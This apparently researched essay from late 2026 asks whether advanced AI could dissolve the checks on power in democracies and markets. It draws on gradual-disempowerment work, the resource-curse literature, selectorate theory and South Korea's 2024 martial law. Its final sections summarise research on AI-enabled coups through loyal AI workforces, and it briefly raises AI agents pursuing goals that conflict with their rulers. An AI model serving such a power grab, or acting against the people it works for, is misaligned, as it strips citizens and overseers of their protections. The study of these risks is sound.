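# Could Advanced AI Break the Checks of Democracy and Markets, and What Political System Could Handle Superintelligence?

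## What are the checks of democracy and markets, and why might AI threaten them?

Checks are the limits that keep people in power from doing whatever they like. Democracies with market economies rely on both formal and informal checks. Formal checks are set out in written rules, and include elections, court reviews, vetoes and competition laws. Informal checks exist because rulers and firms need other people's labour, taxes, purchases or military service. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken the informal checks by doing much of the work that the powerful now need from other people. It could weaken the formal ones by making decisions faster than a court or a parliament can follow them.

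### Written rules and people who can refuse

Elections are the most familiar formal check, since a mayor who leaves the roads full of holes can lose the next one. The separation of powers splits authority among bodies that can block one another, so a president who wants a new palace has to ask a legislature for the money. Courts can rule for one person against a ministry, for example by ordering it to restore a pension it stopped by mistake. A free press can report that a building contract went to the council leader's brother. In the economy, competition law is a check on companies. It lets a regulator forbid the only two supermarkets in a town to merge.

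Informal checks work without a statute. A police officer ordered to fire on a peaceful crowd may refuse, and a tax clerk ordered to audit a minister's critics may deliberately lose the file. Bus drivers can disrupt a city by staying home. A plumber who thinks a tax is unfair can take cash and declare less income, so a government that depends on taxing such people has a reason to keep them fairly content. A customer whose bank raises its fees can switch to another bank. This is an example of market discipline, the pressure that customers, workers, rivals, investors and liability law put on a firm.

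Laws and institutions do little without people willing to carry them out. A judge can order a prisoner's release, but someone at the prison has to open the door. By 1957 the United States Supreme Court had ruled against racially segregated schools, but nine Black students could not safely attend Little Rock Central High School until President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort them. People's power to refuse or leave also does little without laws and institutions to support it. Workers are more willing to strike where the law forbids employers to fire them for it, an officer can refuse an order more safely if a statute makes the order illegal, and a customer can leave a bank only if there is another one.

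When formal and informal checks conflict, the informal ones can win. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. O'Sullivan recounts what followed in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). Employees threatened to leave en masse. Microsoft, the main funder, had no formal control over the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who went with him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Informal checks had defeated the body whose job was oversight. They favour whoever has the loyalty of the people an organisation cannot do without, so they do not necessarily protect the public.

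*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes liberty as a similar balance at the scale of a whole society. It borrows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. The corridor lies between despotism and a state too weak to keep order. Bullock and colleagues think the balance depends partly on technology, and they see no guarantee that it will last. They think AI could upset it in either direction, by giving the state new means of surveillance and control or by giving private actors so much capability that the state can no longer govern them.

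The central claim is that AI may remove the informal checks on power, which come from needing people's cooperation, while leaving the formal ones in place. Suppose machines can do the work of clerks, police officers, soldiers, programmers and factory workers. The country still has elections, courts and competition law, but a government that once needed thousands of willing people can now act with a handful, and a firm that once feared strikes has no workers who could strike. Rulers can then choose whether to obey court orders. This might happen slowly, as people lose influence over an economy and a state that no longer need them, which writers on the subject call gradual disempowerment. It might also happen quickly, if a small group uses AI to seize power without the many accomplices that a coup used to require.

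The claim holds in full only if AI replaces people across most of the work that power depends on. If a tool makes a clerk twice as productive, the work still needs a clerk, who can obstruct an order by deliberately losing a file.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a human can, but writers set different thresholds for it. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, require AI to match or exceed the median human at any cognitive function that people now perform. Bullock and colleagues require it to reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that the definitions are "all over the map", and some disputes over whether AGI has arrived are really about which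 definition to use. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

AI could weaken informal checks without being superintelligent, because a ruler could replace reluctant policemen with machines that do the job about as well. Superintelligence is more of a concern for oversight, since a parliament will struggle to check a decision if none of its members can understand the reasons for it.

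An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend. Whether anyone can align a system far more capable than people is an open technical problem. Solving it would still leave the question of who controls the system, since an aligned system that serves a general carries out the general's wishes. In one respect, solving it would even make matters worse. A clerk who deliberately loses a file or an officer who refuses to fire is misaligned from the ruler's point of view, and an aligned system in their place would obey.

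Lazar and Pascal reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone has bad intentions. They argue that if AGI is better than most people at cognitive tasks, it will probably be better at governing, which consists of designing, applying and enforcing rules. Schools, workplaces and government agencies will then have a strong incentive to let it govern. Once it carries out tasks well, people will be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and later to let it set their priorities. Voters would eventually decide nothing important, without a rebellion or any AI disobeying. People might still have the power to intervene, but Lazar and Pascal argue that people who supervise automated systems predictably fail to use the controls they have. Their claim that this holds "in every domain" is too strong, but a control that nobody uses is a weak check.

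By late 2026 people in the industry were arguing about the same prospect, which they called handover: the deliberate transfer of governing decisions from humans to AI systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "we should not be okay" with a handover, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, also opposes a handover, but he expects very strong forces to push towards it once superintelligence exists, and he thinks every known alternative looks worse in some way. He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence without a good plan for that moment.

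### Where AI stands in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long each task takes a human. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart shows that the tasks the best models could finish 80% of the time grew from a few seconds long in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. The measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks because there are few of them to test. When METR (2026) revised its test suite in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

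*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November 2026, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR's staff thought none of the new tests of AI systems that the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

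If AI speeds up the development of better AI, institutions have less time to adapt. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether this is happening at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though human researchers still direct the work. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between that estimate and 1.9 is a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

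The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, does not explain the change. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs account for much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that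 development could accelerate further.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Some people at OpenAI think AGI has arrived or nearly arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this model as the one that created AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* sets out the case against. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with special software around the model that rival developers cannot use. With neutral software, it scored 62.7%. The test's organisers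 also say that even a perfect score on closed puzzles would not prove general intelligence.

### Doubts about the premise

Naam thinks extrapolations from METR's benchmark greatly overstate the length of the real work tasks AI can handle. At an 80% success rate, he calculates, AI handles tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the models' favour. The extrapolations are 33 to 41 times as long as his figures. Yet OpenAI's data also show agents finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the estimate can be minutes or hours depending on the failure rate one accepts. The stricter standard seems right for the argument about checks, because a government can't do without people while it needs them to catch AI's mistakes. Naam concedes that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly. Even a hundredfold shortfall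 is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one every four months. But he finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly than that between June and October.

Many forecasters have put AGI decades away. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no firm view. The survey also predates every system described above.

 

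The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a harder objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that new methods may come quickly but adoption takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work and risky uses call for caution. Bullock and colleagues, who expect far more from AI, describe an example. A tax department tried out a system that correctly picked out fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still acted late and unevenly, because it had no procedure for following up the warnings. If most institutions are like that one, workers and officials will keep their leverage for a long time, and legislatures will have time to respond. But this is only partly reassuring, because a ruler who wants obedient police may push harder for adoption than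 a tax office does.

Other critics reject the concept. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective human systems, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Gebru and Bender (2026), in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, describe talk of approaching superintelligence as company hype. They say the year's AI hacking incidents resulted from poor security, and that the phrase "rogue model" shifts blame from the firm to its product.

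O'Sullivan gives the fullest political version, treating the superintelligence story as a strategy for power. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology make themselves look indispensable, and that the urgency then becomes an excuse for heavy investment, light regulation and decisions by a few people. He points out that experts have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, which is soon enough to attract money but distant enough to postpone accountability. Meanwhile, he argues, regulators focus on hypothetical systems and neglect today's surveillance and working conditions. He would give citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI and put key computing resources under public or cooperative ownership.

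None of this shows that the technology will stall. A claim can be true even if it serves the interests of the person making it, and the measurements of 2026 should be judged on their merits. But O'Sullivan's complaint about who decides is close to the worry about checks, and parts of it don't depend on any forecast. A foreman might overlook a worker who falls behind, but O'Sullivan writes that in Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and automatically fire those who can't keep up.

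## Would governments still answer to citizens whose work they no longer need?

Governments serve the public partly because they depend on its work and partly because it can vote them out. If AI did most of the work, only the vote would remain, and people disagree about how well it would keep governments accountable on its own. Pessimists argue that rulers have usually shared power with people they needed or feared, and they point to oil states, where rulers can fund the government without taxing many people. Optimists reply that taxing AI companies is not much like selling oil, and that a majority that can still win elections can take the AI owners' money.

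### How citizens could lose their leverage

Democracies and dictatorships both depend on people's cooperation. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states serving human interests. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, and became democracies two generations later.

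If AI takes over most of this work, wages fall as a share of the economy, while the profits of companies that own or use AI rise. The journalist Chris Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in Britain. As that revenue shrinks, the treasury comes to depend on AI profits. Strikes don't disrupt anything if nobody needs the strikers' work, and a tax revolt doesn't reduce revenue if the people refusing to pay have no taxable income. The government gains little by educating these citizens and can ignore them with little risk. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that governments would lose less by taking away citizens' rights, even if nobody had planned to do so.

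*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by analogy with oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think incentives are a core part of the explanation. In their view, powerful actors look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those actors' hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that lives off an oil well has to pay for the well and the road to the port but earns nothing from better schools. AI would create the same incentive. Parents might well still prefer human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to fund the schools that employ them.

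Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people in its army and ministries, and it has some reason to develop other industries because it knows the oil will run out. AI might remove both limits. The Intelligence Curse proposes that the curse is taking hold if other countries' budgets start to look like those of Norway, where oil provides about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75%. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so a similar budget can at most show that a country is at risk.

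Governments might automate their work even if they foresaw that it would weaken citizens' influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push governments towards automation, because a country that relied on slower human officials and soldiers could fall behind. Automated officials would also appeal to rulers because they would be obedient and wouldn't take bribes or build their own power base. Public services might even improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and the state would lose less and less by ignoring voters.

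Pensioners are a problem for this argument. Most do no paid work, they can't strike, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Democratic governments still take great care not to upset them, because they vote in large numbers. Drago and Laine themselves list voting among the reasons to look after people, and that reason would remain even if the financial one disappeared. The pessimists can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to be old one day, in states that still need those workers. No country has had a democracy in which nearly everyone is in the pensioners' position.

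*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, argues that they also tend to assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But people who saw their influence slipping might use what was left of it to interrupt that progress. Dorrell describes two groups of workers who tried. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting in 2023, after striking for nearly five months. American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated cranes and gates, but settled for protection against fully automated equipment. But unions have to renegotiate such contracts, and by the time they do, employers may no longer need the workers. Citizens would face the same problem with a government, and would have to use their temporary strength to win lasting protection.

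### Why elites gave other people the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a model of this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel, credited them with significantly advancing the study of why and when political institutions change. Elites in the nineteenth century held most of the political power, yet they gave the vote to people who could use it to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elites did so because they feared revolution. The timing sometimes fits this explanation. After the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands (Naked Capitalism, *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution*, 2015).

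The elite in the model is whichever group holds power. This is often the rich, but Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) also give the examples of whites in South Africa and, during some periods, the Argentine military. In a country that ran on AI, the elite would be whoever owned or commanded the AI systems.

*Political Economy Lecture 8* (Acemoglu, 2019) models when a poorer majority would gain by revolting against a rich elite. The elite receives a share θ of total income, and the majority receives the remaining 1 − θ. Suppose a revolt would destroy a share μ of the country's output and leave the majority with the remaining 1 − μ. The majority gains by revolting if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which means θ is larger than μ.

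To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the elite takes 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 40% of output (θ = 0.6, μ = 0.4). Out of every 100 dollars, the majority has 40 now and would have 60 after a revolt. The threat of revolt is credible, so the elite has a reason to share. Now suppose AI raises the elite's share to 95%, and a revolt would destroy 99% of output (θ = 0.95, μ = 0.99). The majority has 5 dollars and would be left with 1, so it has no reason to revolt, even though society is far more unequal.

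A small chance of success can reduce the expected value of a revolt as much as a 99% loss of output would. If a revolt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the majority with nothing, the majority gains on average only if p(1 − μ) is larger than 1 − θ. Suppose a revolt would wreck half the economy and has a 2% chance of beating an automated army. Its expected value to the majority is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of output, which is again 1 dollar in 100.

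Elites offered votes instead of money because the threat of revolt comes and goes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, point out that people lose less by revolting during a recession. Suppose μ is 0.4 in a recession and 0.7 in a normal year, while the elite's share stays at 60%. In the recession, the elite could promise the majority 60 dollars out of every 100, as much as the majority would get by revolting. But once the economy recovered, the majority would no longer gain by revolting, and the elite could go back to leaving it 40. The majority can foresee this, so it has reason to revolt during the recession. To prevent that, the elite needs to make a promise it can't easily break. Giving people the vote is such a promise, because the majority then sets taxes in normal years too.

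AI could make revolt permanently hopeless, and an elite that had not yet shared power would then have no reason to do so. Countries that already have the vote are in a better position, since an elite would need a coup or very broad agreement to take it away. But Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that democracy gives the elite a motive for a coup, because the majority votes to redistribute income. Highly unequal societies are therefore less likely to stay democratic. An earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), adds that countries with intermediate inequality redistribute more than very equal or very unequal ones. If a few people owned most of the AI, they would gain a great deal from ending democracy and have less to fear from trying.

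The model leaves out a lot. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, but not because men feared a revolution by women. Many people also support democracy because they think it is fair, and members of an elite can think so too. That belief would offer some protection in a world of powerful AI, but the protection would depend on the elite's children and successors sharing it.

### How many supporters a leader has to please

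A ruler with nothing to fear from a revolt can still lose office if supporters desert. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose backing the leader must keep. In a democracy with majority rule, the winning coalition is just over half the selectorate. A monarch may need just over half the nobility, and an autocrat may need only a few people out of a large selectorate.

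Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a leader has 100 billion dollars to spend on staying in office. Split equally, that is 100 million dollars each for 1,000 backers, but only 1,250 dollars each for 80 million. Suppose also that spending the money on clean air and disease control would be worth 3,000 dollars to every resident. The 1,000 backers would still prefer the cash, but the 80 million would prefer the clean air and disease control. With these figures, cash buys more loyalty only if the leader needs fewer than about 33 million backers. A selfish leader who needs many backers will therefore provide public goods, which benefit everyone.

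AI could shrink the coalition that an autocrat needs to stay in power. A dictator pays his generals well because thousands of soldiers follow their orders, and with automated forces he might need only a few technicians. In a democracy, however, election rules set the size of the coalition. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib defend democratically governed markets as the best institutions for a future with advanced AI. They see no obvious reason why democratic leaders would lose their incentive to provide public goods. If they are right, a leader who needs the votes of 40 million unemployed people has as much reason to please them as one who needs the votes of 40 million workers. That incentive depends on the winner of the election taking office, which the theory assumes will happen in a democracy.

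### What oil wealth has done to politics

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of the argument about lost leverage. A rentier state lives on outside income, such as oil sales, so it depends little on taxing its people. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Mahdavy observed that such a government was freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents because it could pay for its activities without taxing citizens. Later writers reversed a famous slogan and spoke of "no representation without taxation".

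Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the claim on 113 countries with data from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. Greater reliance on oil predicted a lower democracy score five years later, after allowing for income, Islam, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and the year. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Reliance on other minerals also lowered the score, but reliance on food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private producers.

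The results were less clear about why oil had this effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue through personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the theory predicts, but accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Ross suggested that governments also use oil money to buy support and pay for internal security, and that growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. The pessimists' argument about AI relies heavily on taxation, and these results support that part of it only weakly.

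Oil also did much less damage to democracy in richer countries. Ross's model predicted that if a country of 20 million people started exporting $10 billion of oil a year, its democracy score would drop by 0.93 points if average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He noted that large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

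Comparisons between countries can mislead. A country's history might have left it with both an autocratic government and little to sell except oil, in which case the oil would not be to blame. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that when he used a method that allows for lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo made this their main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data from as far back as 1800, they tested whether individual countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. They found no such link, and many of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy.

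In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments in the oil-producing countries nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept better terms. Oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half the rate after 1980. Oil seems to have protected autocrats only once their governments were collecting the profits.

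Researchers still disagree about whether oil wealth hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and freedom. Smith and Waldner think that any oil curse mostly affects the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have modestly helped democracy elsewhere. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. From this literature I conclude only that oil money probably helps some autocratic governments survive, and that there is little sign it destroys established democracies.

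Norway is the usual example of a democracy that did well out of oil. Its public fund holds over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person. But when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable officials and little corruption. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine take this as a warning, because few countries are governed as well as Norway. But if AI profits affect governments as oil money does, the finding is fairly good news for established democracies.

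They may not. Oil states can show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, but every oil state, including Norway, has still needed people to police the streets and serve in the army. They therefore can't show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' obedience either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggest that this difference matters. Both had resource income of slightly over 8,000 dollars per person from 1995 to 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that credible threats of revolt led rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such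 threats would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect nearly all of them early and might have effective autonomous drones to deal with the rest.

### Is taxing AI companies like selling oil?

Goldstein and Salib argue that the pessimists have misapplied the theory of rentier states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, one of its founders, defined a rentier state as one whose income comes from foreigners and goes directly to the government, with only a few people helping to produce it. In a typical Gulf state, the government owns the oil and needs few citizens to extract and sell it. Beblawi wrote that income from within the country would not create a rentier state, even if there was a lot of it.

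A government that taxed private AI companies would still depend on some of its citizens, because the owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike. Ross's results give this argument some support. His measure of taxation included taxes on company profits, so a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have counted as a taxing state, and such states were more democratic. But the companies in his data employed people, whereas an AI company might employ very few and could earn most of its money abroad. Private ownership would then be the clearest remaining difference between AI companies and Gulf oil, and the nationalisations of the 1970s show that governments can end it within a few years.

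The larger difficulty is that only the owners could withhold taxes. If ten families owned the AI, the government would have to listen only to them. Dorrell similarly worries that funding a universal basic income from big technology companies' profits could make governments more responsive to a narrow group of corporate interests. Owners can also move their capital abroad, so they might bargain harder than workers do. Goldstein and Salib accept that ownership matters. They expect democracy to work very differently if the government owns a single dominant AI than if a few companies compete fiercely or cheap AI is widely owned. They add that redistribution would itself spread ownership.

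Goldstein and Salib's boldest argument is that a government could still answer to its citizens even if one private company owned all the AI. Nearly every voter would gain from taxing the company heavily or taking it over, and its owners would have very few votes, so a leader who wanted to stay in office would do what the majority wanted. They concede that taxing or seizing the company would slow growth, but they think the system would be stable as long as a small minority of voters generated most of the country's output.

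If the government took over the company, however, it would own the source of its income, as Gulf states own their oil, and would no longer need money from taxpayers. Voters could demand that it give everyone shares in the company, but they would be relying on it to give away the most valuable asset in the country just after acquiring it.

### Who enforces the result of an election?

Voters can't seize a company on their own. They elect a legislature, which passes a law. If the company resists, a court orders it to comply, and officials take control of its buildings and computers. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, soldiers and officials have to decide whom to obey. If police and soldiers were automated, the outcome would depend on whose orders the machines followed.

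If the AI company supplied and controlled the systems that run the police, its own products would have to enforce the court order against it. If the president controlled those systems, a president who lost an election could stay in office, even if 80 million people had voted for someone else. The winning coalition would shrink from half the voters to the few people who controlled the machines, and selectorate theory predicts that those few would receive the money.

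Goldstein and Salib give some reasons to think rulers would still have something to fear. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that new technology may make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. But more destructive weapons would raise both a revolt's chance of success, p, and the share of output it destroyed, μ, so they would not necessarily make revolt more attractive. A few people with a dangerous virus also don't represent the majority, and a government that feared them might spend more on surveillance and no more on welfare.

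Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents could come into conflict with the ruler. Agents with their own goals and very little wealth might want redistribution too. This could help citizens only if the AI systems are not fully aligned with the ruler, and even then the agents might negotiate a better deal for themselves and leave people out of it.

Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that there is no obvious path from AGI to a dominant institution in a country with regular elections, divided powers and individual rights, which exist to prevent one. This is most plausible if the country automates its economy but keeps people in its courts, police and army. The majority might then lose nearly all its economic leverage and still be able to tax the owners of the AI. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about rivalry between states, such a country would be under pressure to automate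 its army too.

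## Could a small group use AI to seize a state?

Seizing a state takes people to block the parliament's gates, arrest opponents and guard the television station, and any of them may refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, AI would do this work, so a few people could attempt what once took thousands. A president or prime minister would start with the greatest advantage, since soldiers and police already take orders from the government. The head of an AI company would first have to overcome that government, which would be hard unless the company's AI had become far stronger than everyone else's.

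### Why plotters need so many people

Dean Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how AI might concentrate power. In *These Parchment Barriers*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, he observes that a state's monopoly on force has always depended on the support of soldiers, police and officials. Anyone trying to seize power has to win over enough of them, or at least persuade them to stand aside.

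These people also watch one another. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. An officer may go to prison for joining a coup that fails or for resisting one that succeeds. Suppose every officer will join only if the coup seems more likely than not to succeed. If they all put its chances at 40%, nobody joins and it fails. If a confident broadcast raises their estimate to 60%, everybody joins and it succeeds, even though nobody's opinion of the plotters has changed. Plotters therefore have good reason to seize the television station first.

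*Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that loyal AI agents would let a leader avoid this problem, because they would carry out the order without wondering who else would. The post adds that autocrats often protect themselves from coups by keeping rival armed forces, such as a palace guard that could fight the army. Democracies rely more on public belief in the lawful government, professional norms among officers, and having many bodies that can block a decision. All of these protections depend on the plotter needing many people's help.

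### South Korea, December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. Political scientists would call this an attempted self-coup, in which a leader who came to power lawfully tries to escape the limits on that power. Yoon later said he had only meant to warn the country about an obstructive opposition.

The constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by a majority of all its members, or 151 of 300. A military decree banned the Assembly from meeting, police closed its gates, and special forces flew in by helicopter. Some members climbed the fence. Staff piled furniture against the doors, and a crowd outside got in the way of the troops. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, 190 members had reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party.

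Several people in the chain of command had slowed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang testified that he kept the helicopters out of restricted airspace over Seoul for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. The soldiers never did so, and Yoon denied giving the order. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. The deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, said that when a general read him a list of politicians to track down, he stopped writing down the names partway through.

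Yoon gave in before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him on 4 April 2025. The court said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly to end martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

| Step | What people did | Could automation remove their chance to refuse? |
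|---|---|---|
| Declaring martial law | Some ministers objected, but none stopped Yoon | It would make little difference, since this check failed anyway |
| Closing the Assembly | Police shut the gates, but enough members got in | Yes, if machines guarded the whole perimeter |
| Flying in troops | A colonel withheld permission | Yes, if software approved the president's flights automatically |
| Removing the members | Commanders and soldiers held back | Yes, if armed machines obeyed the president |
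| Tracking down politicians | An intelligence official ignored the list | Yes, if a surveillance system did the searching |
| Voting to end martial law | 190 members voted | No, but they would still have to reach the chamber |
| Withdrawing the troops | Soldiers left after the vote | Yes, if the machines ignored the Assembly |

Automation could therefore have removed most of the refusals that mattered, as well as the delay. Assembly members needed time to cross Seoul at night, and a force that arrived ten minutes after the broadcast would have found the chamber nearly empty. The Assembly could have voted later from somewhere else, but its vote would not have stopped armed machines that obeyed only Yoon.

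The case doesn't show that an automated coup would have worked. Yoon's plan was hasty, and a president with obedient machines would still have had to decide how much violence to order against a crowd on live television. Machines might also make some orders harder to give. Kwak could quietly ignore an order given by telephone, but an automated system might record every instruction, and someone would have to explain that record in court if the coup failed.

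### Three ways AI could replace accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed account of how AI could make coups easier. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy using AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They name three things that would raise the risk.

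The most familiar route is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which would replace the soldiers, police and civil servants who can now refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the armed forces. They expect generals to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition with other countries could rush them into using such weapons without proper safeguards. A powerful head of state might then insist that the weapons follow his orders even when they break the law. A leader could also use loyal AI in civilian ministries to censor, spread propaganda and pursue opponents, gradually weakening democracy until a coup met little resistance.

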